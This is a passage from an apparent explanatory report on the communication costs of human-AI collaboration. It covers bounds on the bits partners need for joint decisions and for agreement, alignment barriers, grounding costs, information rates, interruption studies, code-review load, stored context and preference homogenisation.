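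Acting on their reports gets the partners within ε of the best k-bit procedure's payoff, even if nobody can find that procedure. The procedure divides the table into at most 2^k rectangles and takes one action in each. The averages are off by at most τ on any rectangle, so the procedure would lose at most 2^k × τ if the averaged payoffs were the real ones. Acting on the reports would then do at least as well as the procedure, because the reports would reveal everything that affects the payoff. The partners earn the same payoff in the real game, because every figure in the averaged table is a true average over a block that their reports identify. Their loss is therefore at most 2^k × τ, which equals ε when τ is set to ε/2^k.

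The paper's main technical advance is using true averages. Another approximate table could pass the same tests and still mislead the partners, because their reports may be much longer than the short messages the tests cover.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Suppose a one-bit procedure exists and the partners accept a shortfall of 0.1 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Even with the better of the paper's two constants, the theorem guarantees only that each partner will need at most about 1,300 bits. A partner with a billion possible observations could report the exact one in 30 bits. The algorithm may well stop much earlier than this limit, as it does with the revision numbers, but Bedaywi and colleagues report no experiments. The idea of grouping observations by what they imply for the decision is probably more useful than the bound. The researchers suggest applying it to an agent's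 memory, which should keep what will help with later decisions but need not let the agent reconstruct the past.

They also show that an exponential increase in communication is sometimes unavoidable for efficient algorithms. Unless P = NP, meaning that computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perfect procedure that uses fewer than about 2^(CC − 2) bits, where CC is the minimum number of bits that perfect play requires. If ten bits were enough, the procedure such an algorithm finds might use about 256.

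The proof relies on colouring networks. Each partner receives a point in a network, and the two points are either identical or directly linked. The third party has to say which. If q colours are enough to colour every two linked points differently, the person can send the colour of her point and the assistant can reply whether its own point has the same colour. This takes 1 + log₂ q bits, rounded up. Conversely, anyone with a perfect ℓ-bit procedure can turn it into a colouring with at most 2^ℓ colours. The revision numbers are an easy case because they form a single line, for which the two colours "odd" and "even" are enough. In general, finding a colouring is NP-hard even with far more colours than necessary, so finding a short perfect procedure is hard too.

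This result covers only perfect play, so it does not rule out a much more efficient algorithm for partners who accept a small shortfall. It also depends on correlated observations, and the problem may be easier when the partners' observations are independent.

### When partners simply exchange opinions

People seldom design a code before they talk. They say what they think, listen, and adjust. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two honest, rational partners with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both partners know both estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on. The result holds even if neither partner knows what evidence the other has.

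Partners usually need to exchange estimates more than once to agree. Each estimate is a clue to the evidence behind it, so each partner revises after hearing the other, and the revised estimates are new clues. If they keep going, they eventually agree. Aaronson proved that, however much each partner knows, they need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, about a quantity between 0 and 1. For ε and δ of 0.1, this is on the order of 1,000 messages, and two bits per message are enough.

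The bound follows from a limit on how far the estimates can move. When the person announces her estimate, the assistant combines it with its own evidence. Across all cases where she would make the same announcement, the assistant's new estimates average to hers. So if the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, the average square of the latest estimate has risen by at least δε². That average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

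Real conversations look very different from those between ideal reasoners with a common prior. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average. Aaronson also devised a procedure for partners with limited computing power, but it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he did not consider it practical.

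Aaronson counted only the messages that partners need to agree with each other, whether or not they are right, which is a serious limitation for a joint decision. Suppose that in the File Deletion Game both partners announce whether they would run the code. The assistant expects to break even on modern code, so assume that it announces "drop" then. On version 2.0 with legacy code, both announce "run", and if they act on this agreement they lose 1. But the human's announcement reveals that she has version 2.0, and the assistant's reveals that the code is legacy. If they announce once more, both will switch to "drop". Stopping at the first agreement earns 1.75 on average, and one more round earns the full 2.

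More rounds do not always help. Bedaywi and colleagues describe a game in which the partners agree at once, never change their minds and almost always fail. In a game of this kind, a door's code is the sum of two numbers, one known to the person and one to the assistant. Each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,023, and the sum wraps around to 0 after 1,023. Opening the door scores 1 if the code is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Every code is equally likely to each partner, so the higher score makes 0 the best guess. Both announce 0, but neither learns anything from this, because the other would have announced 0 whatever number they held. They open the door once in 1,024 attempts on average. If one partner had read out its number, which takes ten bits, the other could have opened the door every time.

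A third party at the door would need 20 bits, ten from each partner, so the partners who merely agree earn about 2^(−CC/2) of the best possible payoff. Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement *lasting* if further announcements could never change it. They prove that partners in lasting agreement earn at least 2^(−CC/2) of that payoff if no payoff is negative, so this example is essentially the worst case.

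Reaching lasting agreement can also take far too long. Suppose that for any revision number, the other copy is 1.5 times as likely to be identical as to be one revision ahead, and likewise for one revision behind. A partner with two possible neighbours then thinks the copies probably differ, while a partner at 1 or 1,000,000, with only one possible neighbour, thinks they probably match. In a typical case, both partners announce "different" and learn only that neither of them is at an end. Each further round rules out the next number at each end. This takes about 250,000 rounds on average. The partners agree in nearly all of those rounds, but they are wrong whenever the copies are identical. If they had instead told each other whether their numbers were odd or even, they would have known at once whether the copies matched.

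### When agreement is enough

Exchanging opinions works better if the partners' information consists of *substitutes*, which roughly means that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. In the Naples example, knowing the price of the station hotel raises the expected payoff from 70 to 75 for someone who knows nothing else, but adds nothing for someone who already knows when the traveller's train leaves. In 2023 Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner proved that under a strong condition of this kind, partners who agree are also accurate.

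The File Deletion Game has the opposite structure. The type of code is worth nothing to the technician on its own, but it is worth 1 once the technician knows the version. The two halves of the door code are a purer example. A person's goal and an assistant's knowledge of the options often depend on each other in this way. For example, a list of hotels is of little use without some idea of what the traveller wants. Partners in that position should exchange reasons and facts as well as recommendations.

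In 2025, Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth weakened the assumptions behind agreement by dropping the common prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning. A 2026 paper by a larger group adds a condition called *weak learnability*, under which agreement also leads to good decisions. Weak learnability requires that whenever the best fixed action falls well short of the maximum payoff, at least one partner can improve on it by some minimum amount using only its own observation. This must be true for every possible prior over the observations, so the condition still holds after each round of messages.

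Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and one partner can always raise the expected payoff by at least 0.05 until it reaches 0.9. The partners then get there within 18 rounds. With two actions to choose from, each round takes two bits, so they need at most 36 bits. The door code fails the condition because the best fixed guess is nearly worthless and neither number alone improves on it.

Bedaywi and colleagues point out that any game with this property has a low CC_α(G), so their theorem covers it, along with other games in which agreement fails. Their theorem is therefore more general, but the two approaches guarantee slightly different things. Bedaywi and colleagues aim for the best possible action, and their algorithm's running time grows with the number of possible observations. Collina's group compares the partners with the best rule from a chosen class, and their algorithm's running time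 depends on how easy that class is to search. The second approach may be easier to apply to a person and a language model, because nobody could list all their possible observations.

### Many tasks and different priors

Aaronson's bound and the communication game both assume a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops this assumption and considers many tasks at once. N agents, some human and some artificial, face M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that scores every state between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, on every task, the expected scores of any two agents are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

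Nayebi proves that for some tasks and priors, any procedure for reaching agreement needs at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The agents can always reach agreement with order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" in AI systems is intractable and people should settle on a small set of objectives.

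For one person and one assistant, the lower bound is small. N² is always 4, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks, M, and only slowly with the accuracy required. According to the proof in the first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), two agents with a single task need about log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits in the hard case. To agree within 0.05 with 90% probability, they need log₂ 9, or just over three bits. At that rate, a hundred tasks would take a little over 300 bits. Real partners may need many more, but this bound does not prove that they must. The bound becomes prohibitive only when M is enormous, for example if every state of the world comes with its own objective.

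The hard case in that proof has a common prior, so the bound doesn't measure how many extra bits are needed when priors differ. Another of Nayebi's results covers different priors, for agents who first construct a common prior in a particular way and who never change the odds too sharply in response to a single bit. They need at least order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their priors are. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion states, so D can easily be huge. But this bound applies only if partners try to reconcile their whole priors. The traveller and her assistant can disagree about the chance of an airport strike and still choose the same hotel.

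For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi estimates that reaching agreement could take far more computational steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with two agents, one task, a common prior and very loose standards. This is an upper bound for one procedure, which requires the agents to pass for perfect Bayesians, so other methods may need fewer steps. A separate lower bound is more relevant to ordinary assistants. If two agents learn about each other by sampling and their priors differ by only one part in a million, they may need on the order of a million samples before they exchange their first message. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on cases where a mistake would be dangerous rather than trying to cover every case equally.

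One objection Nayebi answers is that real people and machines are not ideal reasoners with perfect channels. Nayebi replies that if agreement is hard even for ideal reasoners, it can only be harder for real ones. This is right if the real agents are attempting the same thing, but a person and an assistant can make their problem easier by leaving most questions unsettled. Nayebi also notes that the agents need not always agree on full expectations, because the objective can mark whether an action is the best one. This brings the model closer to joint decisions, but the agents must still agree on every objective, and the door code example shows that they can agree on an action and still be almost certain to fail.

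Nayebi describes the general lower bound as a worst case in a summary of this work on the forum LessWrong, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*. He treats the number of values as a more basic obstacle than the number of agents, since AI systems mostly need to agree with people rather than with each other. He is also optimistic that many uses involve few values. For example, a coding agent has to write complete, well-documented, working code but does not have to solve morality.

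A commenter there suggested that a model might learn most of what it needs to know about human values from its training data, so that people would only have to point it to the right part. Nayebi replied that the bound applies no matter when the agents obtain the bits, because building such a pointer already requires resolving the same ambiguity during training. The commenter accepted this but noted that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that "some bits are in practice much cheaper than others." The commenter's point matters more for a person working with an assistant, because the developer has already done the work of training the model, and the person only has to supply what is still unresolved when the conversation begins.

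## What it costs people and machines to exchange information

The effort needed to exchange one bit of information can vary widely. A traveller who is already talking to her assistant can answer "early or late?" in a second. If the question interrupts her while she is writing a difficult report, giving the same one-bit answer may disrupt her concentration for much of the morning. The partners therefore need to consider more than the number of bits when deciding whether an exchange is worthwhile.

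### The parts of the price

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides the cost of a conversation into eleven parts. *Grounding* means making sure that a message has become part of the partners' common ground. After one partner says something, the other still has to show that they understood it. The examples here apply the paper's list to the trip to Naples.

| Cost | Who pays | Example |
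|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Sender | She works out how to describe the hotel she wants |
| Production | Sender | She types the description |
| Reception | Receiver | She reads a list of twelve hotels |
| Understanding | Receiver | She puzzles over the term "semi-flexible fare" |
| Start-up | Both | She finds her phone and opens the right conversation |
| Delay | Both | One partner waits while the other prepares a message |
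| Asynchrony | Both | Her "yes, that one" arrives after the assistant has moved on to another hotel |
| Speaker change | Both | One partner has to stop and the other has to start |
| Display | Both | She has to describe a room she would rather point to |
| Fault | Both | She types the wrong date and the assistant searches the wrong weekend |
| Repair | Both | They find the mistake and correct it |

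Partners can often lower one of these costs by accepting more of another, as when someone plans a message carefully to make fewer mistakes. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, which is why a speaker will sometimes start a sentence and let the listener supply the missing name. If the same principle applied to collaboration with an AI assistant, the assistant would do nearly all the work it could, because drafting and rereading take it so little effort.

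For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built on language models. In much of the iterative work they described, the person had to notice that something had gone wrong, guess which assumption the model was missing, and correct it. Teams reduced this burden by narrowing the task, asking the model to restate what it had understood, and building in ways to undo a step. Interviews cannot establish how much time this saved, but checking a restatement clearly takes little time. If an assistant writes "Naples, Italy, 9 to 12 May" before it books, the traveller can read it in two seconds.

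How much checking is worth doing depends on the purpose. Clark and Brennan consider an exchange successful when the partners believe they have understood each other well enough for what they are doing. People gossiping rarely check as carefully as British callers to directory enquiries, who repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time because one wrong digit makes a number useless.

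### Speech, chat and a shared screen

Clark and Brennan illustrate the effect of the medium with a 1984 study by Cohen, in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would mention a small blue cap, wait for the student to find it, and only then explain where it went. Tutors who used a keyboard put the description and the instruction into a single message. Taking turns requires little effort on the telephone, so it makes sense to check each step. Because typing each turn takes more effort, people put more into it and discover misunderstandings later, when they are harder to repair. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that people also tend to use larger instalments in email, faxes and letters.

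A person who talks to an assistant faces similar choices. By voice, she can speak quickly and interrupt when the assistant mishears her, but she cannot look back over twelve spoken hotel descriptions. In a chat, she can reread, revise and take an hour to reply, but typing is slower, and she has to describe the hotel she means in words, such as "the second one, with the balcony". A shared screen lets her point instead, which helps most when the thing is hard to describe. In experiments by Kraut, Gergle and Fussell with pairs solving a puzzle, even a short delay in the picture removed much of the benefit.

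When an assistant works alone for six hours, a misunderstanding can spoil hours of work before anybody notices, so a careful brief matters more than it would in a quick back-and-forth.

### How long a message takes

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average, with little difference among languages. The 17 languages they studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by CNRS, the French national research centre. Speakers of the less dense languages talk faster. Reaching 39 bits per second takes nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but fewer than five at 8 bits each.

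Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at a lower figure, about 10 bits per second, for human behaviour in general. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

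Other skills give similar results. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. This rate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that which key a typist presses counts, but how hard they press it does not. Better hardware may therefore help less than expected. The article also reports Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through a brain implant might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

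Speech appears in Zheng and Meister's own table at both 13 and 39 bits per second. The lower figure assumes a lecturer's unhurried 160 words a minute and 1 bit per character, which is what remains uncertain to a reader who can use everything that came before. The higher figure comes from faster speech and from a count that uses much less of the context to predict each syllable. Anyone comparing messages should therefore stick to one way of counting. At 1 bit per character, and with an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the times are:

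| Message | Size | Expert typing | Unhurried speech | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early" or "late" | 1 bit | 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| Brief of 200 words | 1,000 bits | 100 seconds | 75 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Report of 5,000 words | 25,000 bits | 42 minutes | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |

Most people type far more slowly than an expert. At 40 words a minute, the 200-word brief takes five minutes. Speaking a second language also slows people down. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that second-language speakers produce fewer syllables per second and convey less information in each, so their information rate is very low.

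If the traveller values her time at 30 euros an hour, typing the brief at expert speed costs her 83 cents, and sending the single bit about her train costs less than a tenth of a cent. In the first version of the Naples example, a question costs her 2 euros, so it must take four minutes of her time. Almost none of that time can be spent on transmission.

### Knowledge that is hard to move

Zheng and Meister's typist copies somebody else's words and so has no formulation cost, but the traveller has to find her own. She may know at a glance that a hotel lobby is wrong for her father and still be unable to explain why. She could type 200 words about it in 100 seconds, but she might need an hour to work out what to write, and the assistant might still pick the wrong hotel.

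In 1994 Eric von Hippel, an economist who studies innovation, introduced the term *sticky information* for knowledge like this. He defined the stickiness of a unit of information as the extra expense of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular recipient can use. Information can be sticky because it is a skill or a feeling, because the recipient needs a lot of it, or because the recipient lacks the background to understand it. Because of the last reason, stickiness depends on both partners. For example, the phrase "somewhere like the place in Lisbon" may be enough for an assistant that booked that place, but it is useless to a new one.

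Von Hippel argued that people tend to solve a problem where the sticky information is, which is close to Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the man on the spot. If both partners hold sticky information, the work may go back and forth between them. They can also package one side's knowledge so that the other can use it without learning it. Makers of custom computer chips, for example, built what they knew about manufacturing into design software so that their customers could design the circuits themselves.

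An assistant can do something similar by showing the traveller photographs of three hotel lobbies and asking her to choose one. Her choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but it takes her a few seconds and she doesn't have to put anything into words. However, she can only express preferences about features that differ between the hotels. If all three have steps at the entrance, the assistant can't learn from her choice whether she minds stairs.

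### What an interruption costs

A question also interrupts the recipient's work. In a 2014 experiment, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick measured the immediate effect of interruptions on 300 participants, who carried out steps in a fixed order and had to keep track of their place. The computer occasionally made them stop and type a short code. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which participants then performed the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase, so the participants could still do each step but had lost their place.

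For a 2007 study of ordinary office work, Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. When an email or instant-message alert drew someone away from a task, they spent nearly 10 minutes on the diversion and another 10 to 15 minutes on other things before returning to focused work on the task. At 30 euros an hour, that time is worth between 10 and 12.50 euros. Knowing when the traveller's train leaves is worth 10 euros on a low-price night in Naples, so a question that caused a diversion of this length would use up the whole gain. Giving the same answer in her original request would have taken only a few cents' worth of her time.

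That is probably a high estimate for a single quick question, because the people in the study chose to do other things before they went back, and some of those things were presumably useful. In a 2008 laboratory study, Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of office emails and interrupted some of them with telephone calls or instant messages. Leaving out the time spent on the interruptions, the interrupted groups finished in a little over 20 minutes and the uninterrupted group in nearly 23, with no difference in quality. But the interrupted participants reported more stress, frustration and effort. People can evidently make up lost time for a short while by working harder. The study covered only a single session, so it is unclear whether they could keep this up all day.

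All three studies predate AI agents. An agent's question may be less disruptive than a colleague's, because a person can leave it until the evening without offending anyone. But agents' questions may be more disruptive if one person supervises ten agents and each of them has questions.

### Cheap machine work and scarce attention

The machine's side of an exchange is quickly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to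 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year. At either rate, the machine's share of the cost of most short exchanges would soon be negligible.

Human attention has not become cheaper. Suppose an exchange takes two minutes of the traveller's time, worth 1 euro, and 10 cents of computation. If the price of computation falls 13-fold in a year of record progress, the total drops only 8%, from 1.10 to about 1.01 euros. The saving is larger if the assistant uses the extra computation to reduce the time she spends, by checking its own work, reading old correspondence or cutting a long report down to the one paragraph she needs. But cheaper computation can also take up more of her time, because an assistant can write 5,000 words for a fraction of a cent and she would need 21 minutes to read them.

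*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many pull requests to review.

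| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company-wide figures are consistent with this. If 21% of a volume 3.1 times as large received comments, the number of pull requests with comments grew about 1.7-fold, hardly more than the number of reviewers. So as the volume grew, people kept discussing about as many changes as before and let the rest through with a silent approval or only an automated review, rather than giving each change a little less thought.

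It is less clear whether this harmed the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which fits the idea that some of the reviewers' attention had been unnecessary. However, He and colleagues point out that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and does not capture how easy the code will be to maintain. Reviewers also pass on knowledge about the code, so the company may have lost some of that benefit even if every unread change was correct. The study covers a single company, whose developers chose when to adopt AI.

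Public code allows a rough comparison of how often people review work done with and without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit many changes rather than from a general indifference to AI-written code.

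### How partners learn to say less

The best-known evidence that common ground reduces the effort of communicating comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 abstract paper cut-outs. One student, the director, had the figures in a particular order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. Eight pairs each did this six times, with a new order each time.

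Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director began with a long description of a person skating with two arms stuck out in front and ended with "the ice skater". The pairs' overall error rate was 2%.

There are about 479 million ways to arrange 12 figures, so a director with a perfect code could have sent the order in 29 bits. At 10 bits per second, this would take about three seconds. The average director instead used nearly 500 words in the first round and nearly 100 in the sixth. The students spent most of their early effort building a code, since neither had a name for any of the figures when they started.

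Directors needed fewer words partly because they ran out of figures within each round, and the last figure needs hardly any description. But if that were the whole explanation, the word count would have dropped by the same amount from one position to the next in every round. The drop was 4.6 words in the first round and 0.4 in the sixth, by which time the pairs had names that worked whatever else was on the table.

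In earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2020) repeated the task in a text chat and collected more than 15,000 messages. Different pairs settled on very different names for the same figure, and speakers tended to drop whole phrases after the listener had understood them. Because each pair develops its own shorthand, a name like "the ice skater" may mean nothing to a new listener.

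Language models have been slower to learn to shorten their descriptions. Hua and Artzi reported in 2024 that several models which could interpret images could follow a partner's shrinking descriptions, but did not shorten their own unless heavily prompted. In 2025, they and Wang fine-tuned models on examples of people forming such conventions, which made the models significantly better at forming them. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, who found that assistants often gave overlong answers, did little to check understanding and left most of the work of alignment to the person. All of these tests predate the newest models, which may do better. Failing to shorten descriptions mainly burdens the human partner, who needs about ten seconds to read 41 words and two to read 8.

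### When stored context pays for itself

An assistant that starts each conversation afresh loses the shorthand. Its user can avoid this by storing preferences, keeping a shared project file, or letting the assistant remember earlier conversations, as the main consumer assistants now can. Each of these takes a one-time effort, F, to set up. If the stored information then saves an effort s on each of n tasks, setting it up is worthwhile when n × s is greater than F.

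Suppose the traveller spends ten minutes, worth 5 euros, writing a profile that covers her father's knees, her usual trains and what she will pay for a private bathroom. If the profile saves her two minutes, or 1 euro, per trip, it breaks even after five trips. For someone who travels once a year, it is probably not worth writing. For an organisation, n is the total number of tasks across everyone who uses the record. An office guide that takes an hour to write and saves a minute per use breaks even after 60 uses, which a staff of 50 might reach in a day.

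This calculation assumes the profile is right. If it is wrong with probability p on each trip and a mistake costs L, the average saving per trip is s − pL. Say the profile records that she always takes a late train, but this time she has an early one. On a low-price night, the assistant books the old-town hotel without asking and the pair lose 40 euros. If that happens on one trip in 50, the average saving falls from 1 euro to 20 cents, and the profile needs 25 trips to break even. If it happens on one trip in 40, the average saving is zero and the profile never breaks even.

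Entries in a preference profile go out of date at different speeds. A user's budget may change with her job, but her father's bad knees are unlikely to improve. To correct the profile, she has to remember what is in it, which takes effort. A stale entry can be worse than no entry, because an assistant with an answer on file has no reason to check with her.

A recorded preference can be correct but not apply to every situation. The traveller wants a quiet hotel with a lift when she travels with her father, but perhaps not when she goes away with friends. An assistant that recorded only "prefers quiet hotels" cannot tell which trips the preference covers. Storing the date, the occasion and a few more words of context would help. Even with a complete history, an assistant may not use it well, as the best agent's results in iPrefBench showed.

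Stored context can also be intrusive. The note about her father's knees is medical information about someone who never agreed to its collection, and it might appear when she shares her screen with a colleague. The more an assistant remembers, the more there is to leak or misuse. These losses are hard to put into the formula, but they belong in F and L as much as minutes do. They are a reason to store the few facts that come up often rather than everything she has said.

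Partners can avoid many of these mistakes by showing the assumption when it matters. "Lift and quiet street, as for your last trip with your father?" takes the traveller about three seconds to read, or 2.5 cents of her time. Confirming a stored preference takes far less time than explaining it again. If relying on the profile unchecked would give her a one in 50 chance of losing 40 euros on a trip, confirming it is worth up to 80 cents.

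## How much a person should tell the assistant

A traveller without a stored profile has to decide how much to tell the assistant before it starts work. If she wants what most people want, the assistant can guess most of it. Castro, Gao and Martin modelled this choice in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023, last revised November 2026).

### Why ordinary tastes need fewer words

The model represents a preference as a single number, θ, such as how lively a neighbourhood the traveller wants. Across the population, θ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The assistant knows this distribution but not her place in it. They interact in three steps:

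1. She chooses how precise to be. Her message gives the assistant a number s, which equals θ plus a random error with mean zero and variance v. A careful message has a small v. The message stands for everything she does to steer the result, including later corrections.
2. The assistant applies Bayes' rule. Its best guess is (1 − w)s + wμ, where w = v/(v + σ²). The vaguer she is, the larger w becomes and the more the assistant relies on the population's average.
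3. She takes the result. Her loss is the squared difference between the guess and θ, plus λ times the information she sent.

She can also do the job herself, which gives her exactly what she wants at a fixed cost, Γ. She has to choose at the start whether to use the assistant or work alone.

*Mutual information* measures how much she sends. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about θ that a message brings, and for normal distributions it is

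I = ½ ln(1 + σ²/v) = −½ ln w

The natural logarithm gives I in units called nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Her expected loss from using the assistant is

Loss = w(1 − w)σ² + w²(θ − μ)² + λI

The first term comes from the error in her message, the second from the assistant's pull towards the average, and the third from her effort.

In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, the mean is 0, the variance is 1, λ is 1 and working alone costs 1.4. The best choices for five users are then:

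| θ | Best choice | Information sent | Expected squared error | Total loss | Loss from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Say nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Say nothing | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Send a message | 0.5 bits | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | Send a message | 1.1 bits | 0.36 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 5 | Work alone | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 25 |

The user at 5 does slightly better alone, because her lowest loss with the assistant is 1.49, which requires sending 1.7 bits.

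Users within about 0.87 of the mean say nothing and accept whatever the assistant produces by default, those more than about 4.05 away work alone, and those in between send a message. If users are normally distributed, 61% say nothing, 39% send a message and about one in 20,000 works alone. More people would work alone on a task that was easier to do by hand.

The user at 0.5 does better sending no message than a vague one, because the default misses her preference by only 0.5 and a vague message adds error of its own. She would have to send more than 0.79 bits to improve the result at all, and sending that much would cost her 0.55, more than twice the loss she is trying to avoid.

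Users just inside the lower threshold get the results furthest from what they want. Up to that threshold, users send nothing, so the error grows with their distance from the mean. Beyond it, the default is so wrong that users take more care, and the error falls again. The user at 0.85 therefore ends up with twice the error of the user at 2, but her overall loss is smaller because she makes no effort.

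Castro and colleagues assume that the assistant uses the precision of a message only to decide how far to trust it. But in the example, only users at 2 and −2 would choose to send exactly 1.1 bits. An assistant that knew this could infer from the message's precision how unusual the user was, and would need just one more bit to learn in which direction. A real assistant can probably learn something similar from a long and detailed request, so unusual users may not have to say as much as the model predicts.

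### How individual choices make results more alike

Each user in the model makes a sensible choice, but together they produce less varied results than they would on their own. Castro and colleagues call this *homogenisation*. They prove that if everyone uses the assistant, the variance of the results is lower than the variance of the preferences, and that it falls further as λ rises. At λ = 1, the variance of the results is about 0.53 instead of 1, and 61% of users receive the same result.

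This could get worse if a developer trains the next assistant on these results. The assistant would then expect tastes to be more alike than they are, and would give less weight to an unusual request. Users would have to say more to get the same result, and some would give up and accept the default. Castro and colleagues study an extreme case in which each new assistant's prior is exactly the previous round's results. What happens depends mainly on the people with the most unusual preferences:

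| Conditions, with λ fixed | Outcome over repeated rounds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the assistant, and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the mean | All results become identical after a finite number of rounds | Proof |
| Everyone uses the assistant, and preferences have no such limit but a finite variance | Results never become identical in a finite number of rounds, but their variance may shrink towards zero | Proof |
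| Everyone uses the assistant, and extreme preferences are so common that the variance is infinite | The variance of the results stays infinite | Proof |
| Everyone uses the assistant, and preferences are normal | The variance shrinks | Simulation |
| People can work alone at a finite cost, and preferences are normal | The variance may rise and fall but stays above some positive level | Proof |

Castro and colleagues believe that the variance shrinks to zero in the fourth case, but they have not proved it. Their simulation cannot settle the question, because a computer has to cut off the most extreme preferences. That turns the problem into the first case, where collapse is certain.

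In the last case, unusual users stop using the assistant once it serves them badly enough. The work they do without it then enters the training data and makes the next assistant better at serving people like them.

Making communication easier can also help. Castro and colleagues prove that the full variety can return if λ falls quickly. If it falls too slowly, the assistant may come to expect a single taste, after which it ignores every message.

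Developers can train on more than an assistant's output, so the extreme case is a risk they can avoid. In another simulation, Castro and colleagues replaced 1% of the training data with work by the most unusual people, and the variance settled at 0.57. Replacing 50% with work by people near the average left the variance at only 0.05, because that work resembled what the assistant already produced.

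An assistant's default can also be off-centre. If it leans towards lively neighbourhoods, people who prefer quiet ones have to explain more, while those who like lively ones explain less. Castro and colleagues prove that a small shift of this kind barely changes the average loss, because some people's gains almost cancel others' losses. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction might miss the shift, even though it changes the result for everyone who accepts the default.

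### Choosing from a list instead of explaining

In Castro and colleagues' model, the assistant returns a single result. If it offers several, as with the three hotel lobbies, it also learns something about the traveller's preference from her choice. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) ask in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* how precise her message should be and how many options the assistant should show.

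In their model, each product and each person's taste is a direction in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature that matters. The match between them is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Writing a message takes the user a set amount of effort per nat of information. Choosing among n options counts as ln n nats and has its own rate of effort per nat. She always recognises the best option on the list.

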